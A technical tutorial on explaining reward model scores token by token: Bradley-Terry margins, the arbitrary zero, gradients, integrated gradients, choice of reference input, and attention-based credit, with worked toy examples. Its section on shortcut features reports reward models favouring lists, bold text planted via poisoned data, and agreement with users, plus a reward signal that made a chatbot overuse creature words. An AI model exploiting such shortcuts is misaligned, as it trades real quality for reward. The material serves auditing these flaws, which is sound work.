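# Explaining reward model scores by token: gradients, attention, removal and counterfactual edits

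## What a reward model score is and what it means to explain it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use it in place of those judges, mostly to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, but also to pick the best of several drafts or to filter data. The score comes with no explanation, so attribution methods try to provide one by giving each token of the response (a word or piece of a word) a number for its contribution to the score. The result usually appears as a heat map, with one colour over tokens that raised the score and another over tokens that lowered it. To read the map correctly, one has to know what the score means and also what it means for a token to have "raised" it, which is harder to establish.

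### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt x and marks one as better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, turns such verdicts into numbers. It gives each contestant i a positive strength p_i and sets the chance that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as p = e^r, the chance depends on a single subtraction:

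P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, which is the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt. A margin of 0 corresponds to a predicted 50% chance that the first response is preferred, a margin of 1 to 73%, and a margin of 2 to 88%. For one training pair, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss as −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The training data doesn't include a value for any response on its own.

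The network itself is usually an existing language model with a new last layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its hidden state, a long vector of internal values at each token position, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) removed that layer and trained the rest to output one number. The design has lasted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built its conventional reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a layer that reads the hidden state of the end-of-response token. This final layer is the reward head, and Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the insides of reward models, writes it as

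r = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a constant.

The head reads only the last position, so an apology in the first line can affect the score only through what the layers below carry forward to the end of the text. Those layers add their outputs together to form h, and the head is linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per layer component. Nadaf uses this split. The score does not split exactly into one contribution per token, because the layers mix the tokens in nonlinear ways before the head multiplies h by w. Nadaf also points out that a component's contribution to h is not the same quantity as the effect of knocking that component out.

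The formula does not cover every design. ArmoRM, one of the two models in Nadaf's experiments, scores 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Generative reward models write a critique first and derive the score from it.

### The arbitrary zero

Suppose we add the same constant C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. Then

(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + C(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

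Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities or the loss, because the constant cancels when two responses are compared. No amount of data comparing responses to the same prompt can therefore distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which penalises drift from a starting model.

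Developers who want a zero point for the scores have to choose one. In 2022 the OpenAI team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) added a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each pair towards summing to zero. The term was added so that several reward models could be combined, because a median of their scores is meaningless if the models have different zeros.

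Without such a convention, reward models can score on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across the tokens the models share, the mean score ranged from −30.4 for one model to +16.6 for another. Two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork had means of −30.4 and −9.3, so a score of −9 would be very high for the first and about average for the second.

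The unit of the score also varies between models, because not every reward model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss. That loss fixes a unit, since doubling every margin changes the predicted probabilities. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argued that later use of a reward model requires only the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would serve. Nadaf has since found average margins of 4.5 to 9.4 for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM on the same benchmark pairs. A token attribution of 0.5 would be small next to the Skywork margins but at least five times the average ArmoRM margin. Anyone comparing attributions across models should first convert them to shares of the margin.

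The offset a reward model learns for a prompt has no bearing on why one response beats another to the same prompt, but it can apparently carry information about quality across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, yet the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairs, whose loss does not constrain the offset.

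### Explaining a score and explaining a margin

Because the zero point is arbitrary, explaining why a response scored 3.5 requires a comparison. Attribution methods for a single score compare the real input with a reference input, an uninformative text such as the same response with every word replaced by a null token. Some of these methods have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the real input's score minus the reference input's score, so they explain a difference even when applied to one score. The constant b cancels in this difference, and so does C(x) if the reference input keeps the original prompt. If the reference input blanks the prompt too, the prompt offsets no longer cancel, and the attributions include a quantity that the pairwise loss never constrained.

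An explanation of a margin compares a response with a real competitor instead of the blank text. It divides w · (h₁ − h₂) among the tokens of both responses, and the result can differ considerably from a heat map of one score. If two responses open with the same apology, a heat map of either score may colour the apology strongly, although it does little or nothing to separate the two. A response may also lose because it lacks a warning that its rival includes, and a heat map of the losing response alone cannot show this because the missing warning has no tokens to colour.

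The margin is therefore the better target for explaining why a model ranked one answer above another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) explains the margin without scoring tokens. It rewrites the responses along named attributes and looks for some rewrites that reverse the ranking and others that preserve it, though a given pair may have no rewrite that reverses its ranking. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated verbal explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model, filtered them with counterfactual tests and identified six suspected superficial cues. Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs that target such cues improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general performance.

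### Shortcut features

Most users of attributions want to find those six cues. A shortcut feature raises the score because it appeared alongside preferred answers in training, not because it makes an answer better. List formatting is the standard example. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The paper also tested preference models on pairs of rewrites that differed mainly in structure, and the models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of cases.

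Very little bad data may be enough to produce such a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately contaminated training data. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response with bold text was falsely labelled better than the same response without it, and in 1.4% of pairs, lists were given the same false advantage. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on this mixture favoured bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

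A reward model's score cannot show whether a given feature is a shortcut. Human readers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also liked structure, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the safety questions of a reward-model benchmark for surface cues and found that apologetic refusals were associated with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. That figure describes the benchmark's answers, not the behaviour of any reward model, and a polite refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request. The apology becomes a shortcut when a reward model gives it credit where refusing is wrong or irrelevant. A heat map can show that "I'm sorry" receives credit, but deciding whether the credit is deserved requires a separate judgement.

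Some shortcuts depend on single words, which is the favourable case for token attribution. Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words scored higher in eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question, and in five of ten after they controlled for how positive the words were. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Both accounts refer only to a reward signal, which may not have come from a scalar head, but a token-level audit would suit this kind of fault well.

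Other shortcuts don't correspond to any obvious part of the text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, and found no way to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. Inside the model, the bias overlaps with useful signals. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that current reward models rely on several such features at once, including length and overconfidence, and warns that correcting one can shift the pressure of training onto another. This is a fair argument for attributions over targeted tests, since an auditor who checks only for length will miss the other features.

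### Four questions behind one heat map

"This token raised the score" can mean at least four things, and a coloured word looks the same under all of them.

| Question | Change to the input | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score react to a tiny change? | A very small step in the token's embedding, the vector that represents it | Gradient |
| How much does the token add relative to a reference input? | The whole input moves from the reference to the real text | Integrated gradients |
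| What happens when the token is gone? | One token disappears and the rest stays | Leave-one-out |
| What happens when the text is different? | A fluent rewrite changes one feature | Counterfactual edit |

The first two differ wherever the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, where the curve is flat and the gradient is zero. A gradient map would therefore give x a value of zero, although x accounts for the entire output.

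A network still needs some input when a feature is removed, so every removal method must adopt a convention for taking the feature away, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) stresses. For reward models, one current convention, from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), is to replace token i with the padding token and take the original score minus the new one as the attribution. Nobody would write the resulting text, so part of the drop may come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of the word. A fluent rewrite avoids this damage but changes many tokens together, so the score difference can be attributed to a feature, such as having an apology, but not to any one token.

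Better engineering will not generally make the four answers agree. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed, for neural networks in general, that the methods it compared give attributions that add up to the effect of removing any subset of features only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, including the reference, the path from it to the real input, and how a feature's presence is defined.

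### A toy reward

A reward with three features is enough to make the interaction problem visible. Let a response have a correct answer a, a polite opening b and a polite closing c, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let

r = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc)

The bracket equals 1 when one or both courtesies are present, so one courtesy raises the score as much as two.

| | No courtesy | Opening only | Closing only | Both |
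|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Here a stands for content and the courtesies stand for a shortcut. A blunt correct answer scores 2 points higher than a blunt wrong one, which gives the correct answer an 88% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the wrong answer has a polite opening, the margin falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Adding 10 to all eight scores would change neither probability. If both answers are polite, the margin returns to 2, because the courtesies add 1.5 points to each score and cancel out.

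We know the whole formula, but it does not determine how to divide those 1.5 points between the opening and the closing when both are present. The term −1.5bc depends on both features together, and a list with one number for each of the three features has no separate entry for it.

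## Gradients and integrated gradients on a reward head

Any method that assigns one number each to the toy reward's opening and closing needs a rule for splitting the 1.5 points they share. Gradient methods use derivatives. A reward model's score is differentiable with respect to the token embeddings, so backpropagation, which is used to train the model, can also compute how the score responds to small changes in each token's embedding. The simplest gradient method takes little more computation than scoring the response, but it assigns zero to both the opening and the closing.

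### The gradient of a score

Tokens are discrete, but the model's first layer turns token i into an embedding e_i, and the score varies continuously with the entries of that vector. The gradient

g_i = ∂r / ∂e_i

lists, for each entry of e_i, the rate at which the score rises as the entry rises. With a reward head r = w · h + b, the chain rule gives g_i = J_iᵀw, where J_i is the matrix of rates at which the last token's hidden state h changes with e_i. The constant b drops out, and so does the prompt offset C(x) if one differentiates with respect to response tokens alone. Gradients therefore avoid the arbitrary zero, though not the arbitrary unit.

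The two responses pass through the model separately, so a gradient map of the margin consists of the two single-score maps, with the signs reversed for the response whose score is subtracted. It matters that one differentiates the margin rather than the predicted preference probability σ(margin). Using the probability multiplies every gradient by σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but about 0.011 at 4.5 and 0.00008 at 9.4, the two ends of the range of Nadaf's Skywork margins. The order of tokens within a pair stays the same, but near-ties would dominate an average over many pairs.

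A heat map needs one number per token, but g_i is a vector. One option is to use its length, either the sum of its entries' absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). A length is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the score is to a token but not whether the token pushed the score up or down.

### Gradient times input and the null-token estimate

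Gradient times input recovers the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, g_i · e_i. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this method to linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction.

The product also has a more specific meaning. Let n be the embedding of a null token, and suppose n replaces e_i while the rest of the response stays. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new score from the gradient at the old one:

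r(with n in place of e_i) ≈ r + g_i · (n − e_i)

and therefore

r − r(with n in place of e_i) ≈ g_i · (e_i − n)

The left side is the exact effect of the swap, and measuring it takes one extra forward pass per token. The right side is an estimate that takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole response, because the backward pass computes every g_i at once. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses this estimate to turn a process reward model's scores for each step of a solution into rewards for single tokens.

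Gradient times input is the same formula with the zero vector as n, so it involves a choice of null token even if nobody made that choice deliberately. Replacing n with another null embedding n′ changes the attribution of token i by g_i · (n − n′). Since g_i differs from token to token, the attributions don't all change by the same amount, and the tokens' ranking can change.

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps, and replacing a whole word is not a small step. The toy reward r = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc) shows how far off the estimate can be. Its gradients are

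∂r/∂a = 2, ∂r/∂b = 1.5(1 − c), ∂r/∂c = 1.5(1 − b)

The partial derivatives at the full response, where a = b = c = 1, are 2, 0 and 0. If the reference input has every feature absent, gradient times input gives the same three numbers, because each feature changes by 1. They add up to 2, but the full response scores 3.5 more than the empty one. The missing 1.5 points are the entire contribution of politeness.

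This is saturation. Once either the opening or the closing is present, adding the other doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero for both when the response contains both. In the blunt correct answer, which contains neither, the plain gradient is 1.5 for each. An auditor who used gradients to look for a politeness shortcut would therefore find it in the curt responses and miss it in the polite ones. The reward head can't cause this saturation because it is linear. The saturation arises in the layers below, wherever one phrase has already triggered the feature that a second phrase would trigger.

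### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy, published in 2017, is to measure the gradient all the way from the reference input to the real one. Let every response token start at the null embedding n and move in a straight line to its real embedding, so that at position α, between 0 and 1, token j sits at n + α(e_j − n). Let g_i(α) be the gradient for token i at that position. Its attribution is

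A_i = (e_i − n) · ∫₀¹ g_i(α) dα

Integrated gradients uses the same vector e_i − n as the null-token estimate, but replaces the gradient at the end of the path with the average gradient over the whole path.

In the toy reward, all three features rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is 2 throughout, so a receives 2. The gradient for the opening is 1.5(1 − α), which falls from 1.5 to 0 and averages 0.75, so the opening receives 0.75. The closing receives 0.75 by the same calculation. The three attributions sum to 3.5, which equals the difference in reward between the full and the empty response.

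The case for the method rests on axioms, properties that its inventors thought any attribution should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | A lone courtesy worth 1.5 points cannot get zero |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that the function ignores gets zero | A token with no effect anywhere stays uncoloured |
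| Implementation invariance | Networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions | Only the scores matter, not how the layers compute them |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of functions gets the weighted sum of their attributions | The map of a difference of scores is the difference of the maps |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the output minus the reference output | The numbers on the map are points of score |
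| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | Opening and closing share their 1.5 points evenly |

Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as the flat one-variable function in the 2017 paper shows. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid the problem of flat regions by sending finite differences back through the network instead of gradients. But the chain rule doesn't always hold for finite differences, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attribution maps.

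*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the hope that enough axioms may leave only one method. The original list comes close. Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on dividing a project's costs among its participants implies that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. A path method adds up gradients along a route from the reference to the input on which no feature's value reverses direction. Among methods that use a single route, only the one that follows a straight line also guarantees symmetry.

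The restriction to a single path matters, because one can also average over all the paths that switch features on one at a time. This yields the Shapley value, the average amount a feature adds to the score across all orders. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each input. If a reward model scored a response by the weaker of its accuracy and its clarity, integrated gradients would credit only the weaker quality. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

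Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between a network's hidden layers, adds an axiom that does single out the straight line, namely that attributions should behave sensibly when the coordinates are rotated. The argument also applies to embeddings, because their individual entries have no agreed meaning. Rotation changes the L1 norm of a gradient but not a product such as (e_i − n) · g_i, which is another reason to distrust L1 maps. One commenter on the post rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method satisfies it. A reply argued that attributions without some such bound can hardly be called attributions. For a reward score, completeness is at least useful because it puts the map in the same unit as the margin it should explain.

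*GrAInS* (2025), which introduces a method for steering a model's output by identifying influential tokens, compared integrated gradients with plain gradients and with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions, both for text-only models and for models that also take images, but none of the models tested was a reward model.

### Computing the integral and checking the sum

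No one can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

A_i ≈ (e_i − n) · (1/m) Σ g_i(k/m), for k = 1 to m

Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. With m = 1, the only point is the real input, and the formula reduces to the previous method's null-token estimate. As m grows, the formula approaches integrated gradients, using more computation to account for curvature.

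In the toy reward this sum gives each courtesy 0.75(1 − 1/m), which is 0 with one step, 0.675 with ten and 0.7425 with a hundred. The corresponding totals are 2, 3.35 and 3.485. Completeness means the total should be 3.5, so the error is visible. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend comparing the total with the score difference and raising m if they differ. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the score difference, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system whose output was highly nonlinear.

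A 5% tolerance can be too loose for a reward model. If a response scores 12 points above its null text, the check accepts up to 0.6 unexplained points, which is more than the 0.5-point margin between the toy reward's blunt correct answer and its wrong answer with a polite opening. If the map is meant to explain why one response beat another, the error should be small relative to that margin, not just relative to the distance from the null text. Nadaf's split of a score among the model's layer components is held to a stricter standard. Those contributions plus the constant b must reproduce the score to floating-point precision, and the library's tests enforce this.

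Passing the completeness check shows only that the attributions add up to the score difference between the input and the reference. Every path method passes it, and so does a map that assigns the whole difference to the first token. The check also doesn't test whether the reference input was sensible.

### What counts as an empty text

Images have a natural reference input, the black picture, but text has several candidates. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text. It advises users to justify their choice because it can change the attributions dramatically. Apollo Research said it knew no principled way to choose a reference for hidden layers either.

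Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's 2017 advice on choosing a reference input for integrated gradients transfers badly to reward models. They recommended an input for which the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. This suits classifiers, where zero means that the class is absent, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary. They also recommended the all-zero embedding, arguing that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings and that zero is therefore the least important value, though they acknowledged that it corresponds to no valid input.

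In their translation experiment, they set every embedding in the reference input to zero except the start and end markers. A conventional reward head reads the hidden state at the end of the response, so zeroing the end marker would also alter the position the score comes from. It seems safer to keep the prompt and the markers real and to zero only the words of the response.

In the toy reward, a bad reference can hide the effect of politeness. Suppose the reference text, meant to be empty, already contains a polite opening, so that the path runs from (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The opening doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is 0. The closing does change, but its gradient is 1.5(1 − 1) = 0 along the whole path, so its attribution is also 0. The answer's attribution is 2, which equals the score difference, 3.5 − 1.5. The attributions therefore pass the completeness check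 even though they give politeness no credit.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* gives evidence that the choice of null token matters on real reward models. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in four runs that differed only in the null token. The token rewards came from applying the null-token estimate to a process reward model, and each trained model was evaluated by its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

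| Null token | Accuracy after training | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% | Familiar from pre-training, but almost never occurs inside a response |
| Mean of the vocabulary's embeddings | 52.5% | Artificial vector, never an input in training |
| Zero vector | 51.4% | Artificial vector, never an input in training |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% | Signals a finished response, which bears on what the reward model judges |

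Accuracy was 50.6% without attribution, when each token received the reward of its whole step. Using the end-of-turn token as the null token was therefore slightly less accurate than not dividing the reward. The paper's explanation fits the toy case, since a null token that carries its own signal adds information when it should remove it.

These figures measure how useful each null token's rewards were for training. They don't measure faithfulness, because an attribution map can help training without matching how the score depends on the text. The method also dropped the sign of each attribution, so the comparison doesn't test whether the estimate gets the direction right. A direct test would compare g_i · (e_i − n) with the score change after actually replacing token i with each null token.

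*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes even the winning choice. It argues that language models which write from left to right have no trained reference, because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The paper's own model is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask token does come to represent the absence of information at a position. This conflicts less than it seems with the reward-model experiment, where the padding token also marks the boundary between documents in pre-training and so appeared often in the training data. It appeared there as a boundary, however, and not as a gap in the middle of a sentence, and most reward models start from left-to-right models with the same limitation.

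Length adds a further complication when the target is a margin. Blanking a response keeps its number of tokens, so a long response has a long reference and a short one a short reference. By completeness, the attributions for the first response minus those for the second sum to

[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r(ref₁) − r(ref₂)]

If the reward model prefers longer texts even when they consist of null tokens, that part of the preference is in the second bracket, and neither map assigns it to any token. Reporting the two reference scores beside the maps would reveal it.

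### Paths that stay near real words

Integrated gradients also depend on what the model does between the reference and the real text, where no text exists. Consider a second toy reward,

r₂ = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc²)

The new formula gives all eight possible responses the same scores as the original, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But integrated gradients assign 1.0 to the opening and 0.5 to the closing, instead of 0.75 each. The gradient for the closing at the full response also changes from 0 to −1.5. The two formulas' maps disagree even though no experiment with real responses could distinguish the formulas. Implementation invariance does not prevent this disagreement, because the two functions differ at fractional inputs.

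A real reward model has the same problem at every point of a straight path, because a point halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "sorry" doesn't represent any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) replaced the straight path with one that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. Their algorithm starts from the actual word and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours. It then adjusts any entries of the anchor's embedding that fall outside the range between the word and the reference, so that no entry moves away from the reference along the path. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

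They tested the method on three language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews. One measure replaced the top-ranked 20% of words with zero padding and recorded the change in the log-probability of the model's prediction, where a larger drop is better. For the smallest model on single sentences, gradient times input produced a change of −0.40, ordinary integrated gradients −0.95 and the better discretized variant −1.26. The new method did best in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also beat the straight path on all three datasets for that smallest model, which suggests that much of the gain came from staying close to real words. One weakness of the measure is that a review with a fifth of its words zeroed out is, like points on the straight path, unlike anything from training.

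The bent path also complicates the completeness check. Adding steps along a straight line reduces the error, but in Sanyal and Ren's method it makes the path longer, and the error grew. They reduced it by inserting midpoints into an existing path. Three rounds of this cut the average error from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly weakened the result on the word-replacement measure.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) addresses a different defect, which is that the ordinary path degrades all the words at once. It moves one word at a time from the reference to its real embedding while the other words keep their true values. The intermediate texts are much closer to real ones, but saturation returns. Because only one word moves, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes its attribution, summed over the entries of the embedding, equal to the score of the full text minus the score with that word at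 the reference. This is the exact result of the null-token swap, which one forward pass per word would also give. In the toy reward, the attributions are again 2, 0 and 0.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) is a later attempt to integrate along a curved path that stays near real words. According to Bau Lab, it outperforms the standard method on sentiment and question-answering tasks. Results from classifying short inputs are weak evidence for which path to use when explaining a preference score over a long response.

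### Gradients from a judge's verdict

Many developers now use a general language model as the judge instead of a trained reward head. The judge reads a prompt, a response and a criterion, and answers in text, so there is no scalar r to differentiate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, take the verdict token instead. Their judge, a frozen copy of the model in training, outputs "True" or "False" for whether the response meets a criterion. If z is that token, the gradient for response token t is

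g_t = ∂ log p(z) / ∂e_t

and its raw attribution is b_t = g_t · e_t, which is gradient times input with the zero vector as the implicit reference. Zhang and colleagues derive it from the Taylor expansion, with all response embeddings set to zero together, and say they chose zero for simplicity. A softmax then converts the raw values into shares,

α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σ exp(b_k/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the shares concentrate on a few tokens. Each token's reward is its share times the reward for meeting the criterion. Where a response has several criteria, the algorithm computes shares for each one that the judge marks as met, weights them and adds them up.

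The shares sum to 1 whatever the gradients are, so the token rewards always add up to the reward for the criterion. This resembles completeness but can't be used to check anything. The softmax also removes the sign. With τ = 1, two tokens with raw attributions of 1 and −1 receive 88% and 12% of the reward, even though the second token counted against the verdict.

Unlike a score from a linear reward head, a log-probability has a fixed zero, but it also saturates. If nearly all of the judge's probability is split between two tokens, the gradient of log p(True) is (1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between their logits, the raw values before conversion to probabilities. This factor shrinks every raw attribution as p approaches 1, a hundredfold at p = 0.99, and the softmax then returns almost equal shares unless τ is very small. Differentiating the logit gap instead would remove the factor.

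For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues use a scalar head. They differentiate V, the score an outcome reward model gives the whole solution, and compute each token's share as before. Each token receives its share as a reward, and the last token also receives V, so that the rewards also reflect the overall score. In the judge setting, they also compared the signed product with plain gradient norms. Training with the product gave better results on three of four benchmarks, and the L1 norm did slightly better on the fourth.

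A token map depends on which output is differentiated, and papers on preference training don't always use a preference score. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights tokens by the L1 norm of the gradient of the largest next-token logit at the end of the sequence. It blends this with a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, partly because the gradients are noisy and partly to offset language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text. The gradient measures how sensitive the model's most likely next token is to each earlier one, so it would give a low weight to a sentence that made the response preferred but had little influence on what the model would write next.

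## Attention weights as attributions

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because a transformer already computes them when it scores a response, whereas every gradient method needs at least one backward pass. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit, which uses these weights to divide a reward model's score among the tokens of a response. A language model in training then receives a reward for each token as well as, or instead of, one reward at the end.

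### From attention weights to token shares

Attention moves information between positions in a text. In each layer, every position has three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t gives to position i depends on how well t's query matches i's key:

α_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sum runs over every position that t can attend to. In a left-to-right language model, and so in most reward models, these are t and all earlier positions. The output at t is the weighted average of the values, Σ α_{t,i} v_i. A layer does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and each copy is called an attention head.

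Because the reward head reads only the last position, Chan and colleagues take the last token's weights in the last layer, average them over the heads, and rescale them so that the weights on the response tokens sum to 1. If ᾱ_i is the resulting share of token i, its attribution is

A_i = ᾱ_i · r(x, y)

They chose the last layer as the most relevant to the final prediction and left open whether particular heads or layers would work better. The rescaling discards the attention on the prompt, so if 60% of the attention goes to the prompt, the remaining 40% is scaled up to 100%.

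As with the softmax shares in *Grad2Reward*, the attributions always sum to the right total, so checking the sum can't reveal an error. Chan and colleagues tested the method by training language models with it, which doesn't test whether the attributions are faithful.

### What a weight leaves out

The exponential in the formula makes every weight positive, so every token's attribution has the same sign as the whole score. If a helpful answer contains one insulting sentence and still scores above zero, the insult receives a positive attribution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a response with both good and bad parts will tend to score near zero, which shrinks all its attributions. They suggest DeepLIFT as an alternative that can detect negative contributions but requires more computation.

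A weight also ignores what the last token receives from a position. In one head, position i passes on α_i v_i, and a matrix O then maps this vector into the hidden state. If we ignore the processing between this step and the reward head w, position i adds

α_i (w · O v_i)

to the score. Suppose the first token of a response has a weight of 0.6 and its bracket equals 0.1, while "sorry" has a weight of 0.1 and a bracket of 4. The first token adds 0.06 points and "sorry" adds 0.4, but the attention map makes the first token look six times as important. If the bracket for "sorry" were −4, the word would lower the score by 0.4 points and the map would look the same. Colouring tokens by the full product would restore the size and the sign at little extra cost, though only for what passes through this one layer.

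Large attention weights on uninformative tokens are common. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two responses was better and recorded the last layer's attention from the one-token verdict to both responses. These prompted judges have no reward head, but the attention calculation is the same. In one model the first token of a response drew 12.6% of the attention, roughly 30 times an equal share in a response of average length. In another it drew 8.3%. Huang and colleagues inspected the opening tokens and found that they mostly belonged to stock phrases, so they manually reset the first token's weight to the average.

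After this correction, most of the ten highest-weighted tokens for the first model were judgement words such as "Yes", "True" and "Negative". Their high weights may be due to short responses rather than the judge attending to verdicts. The weights in each response sum to 1, so a token in a three-word answer gets a far larger share than a token in a long essay. Words like "True" and "Neutral" probably come from short answers to classification questions. The fragment "Ye" had an average weight of 82% in the rejected responses, which would be hard to reach in a long text. The correction was also not applied to responses of fewer than five tokens.

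Even a correct attention weight applies to the hidden state at a position, not to the word there. By the last layer, that state already contains information from earlier tokens. In "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.", the state at the full stop can encode the whole refusal. If the last token gives the full stop a large weight, a heat map highlights the full stop, although the score depends on the sentence. A heat map can also miss words that affect the score. Earlier layers have already added information from the rest of the response to the last token's own hidden state, and the last layer only adds to it. An apology whose information reached the last token in layer 10 can raise the score while receiving no attention in layer 32.

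### Multiplying by an arbitrary zero

The attribution formula multiplies each token's share of attention by the score, and the score's zero point is arbitrary. In the toy reward, the polite, correct response scores 3.5. If half of the attention goes to the answer, 20% to the opening and 30% to the closing, their attributions are 1.75, 0.7 and 1.05. Subtracting 5 from every response's score changes no margin between responses, but it changes these attributions to −0.75, −0.3 and −0.45.

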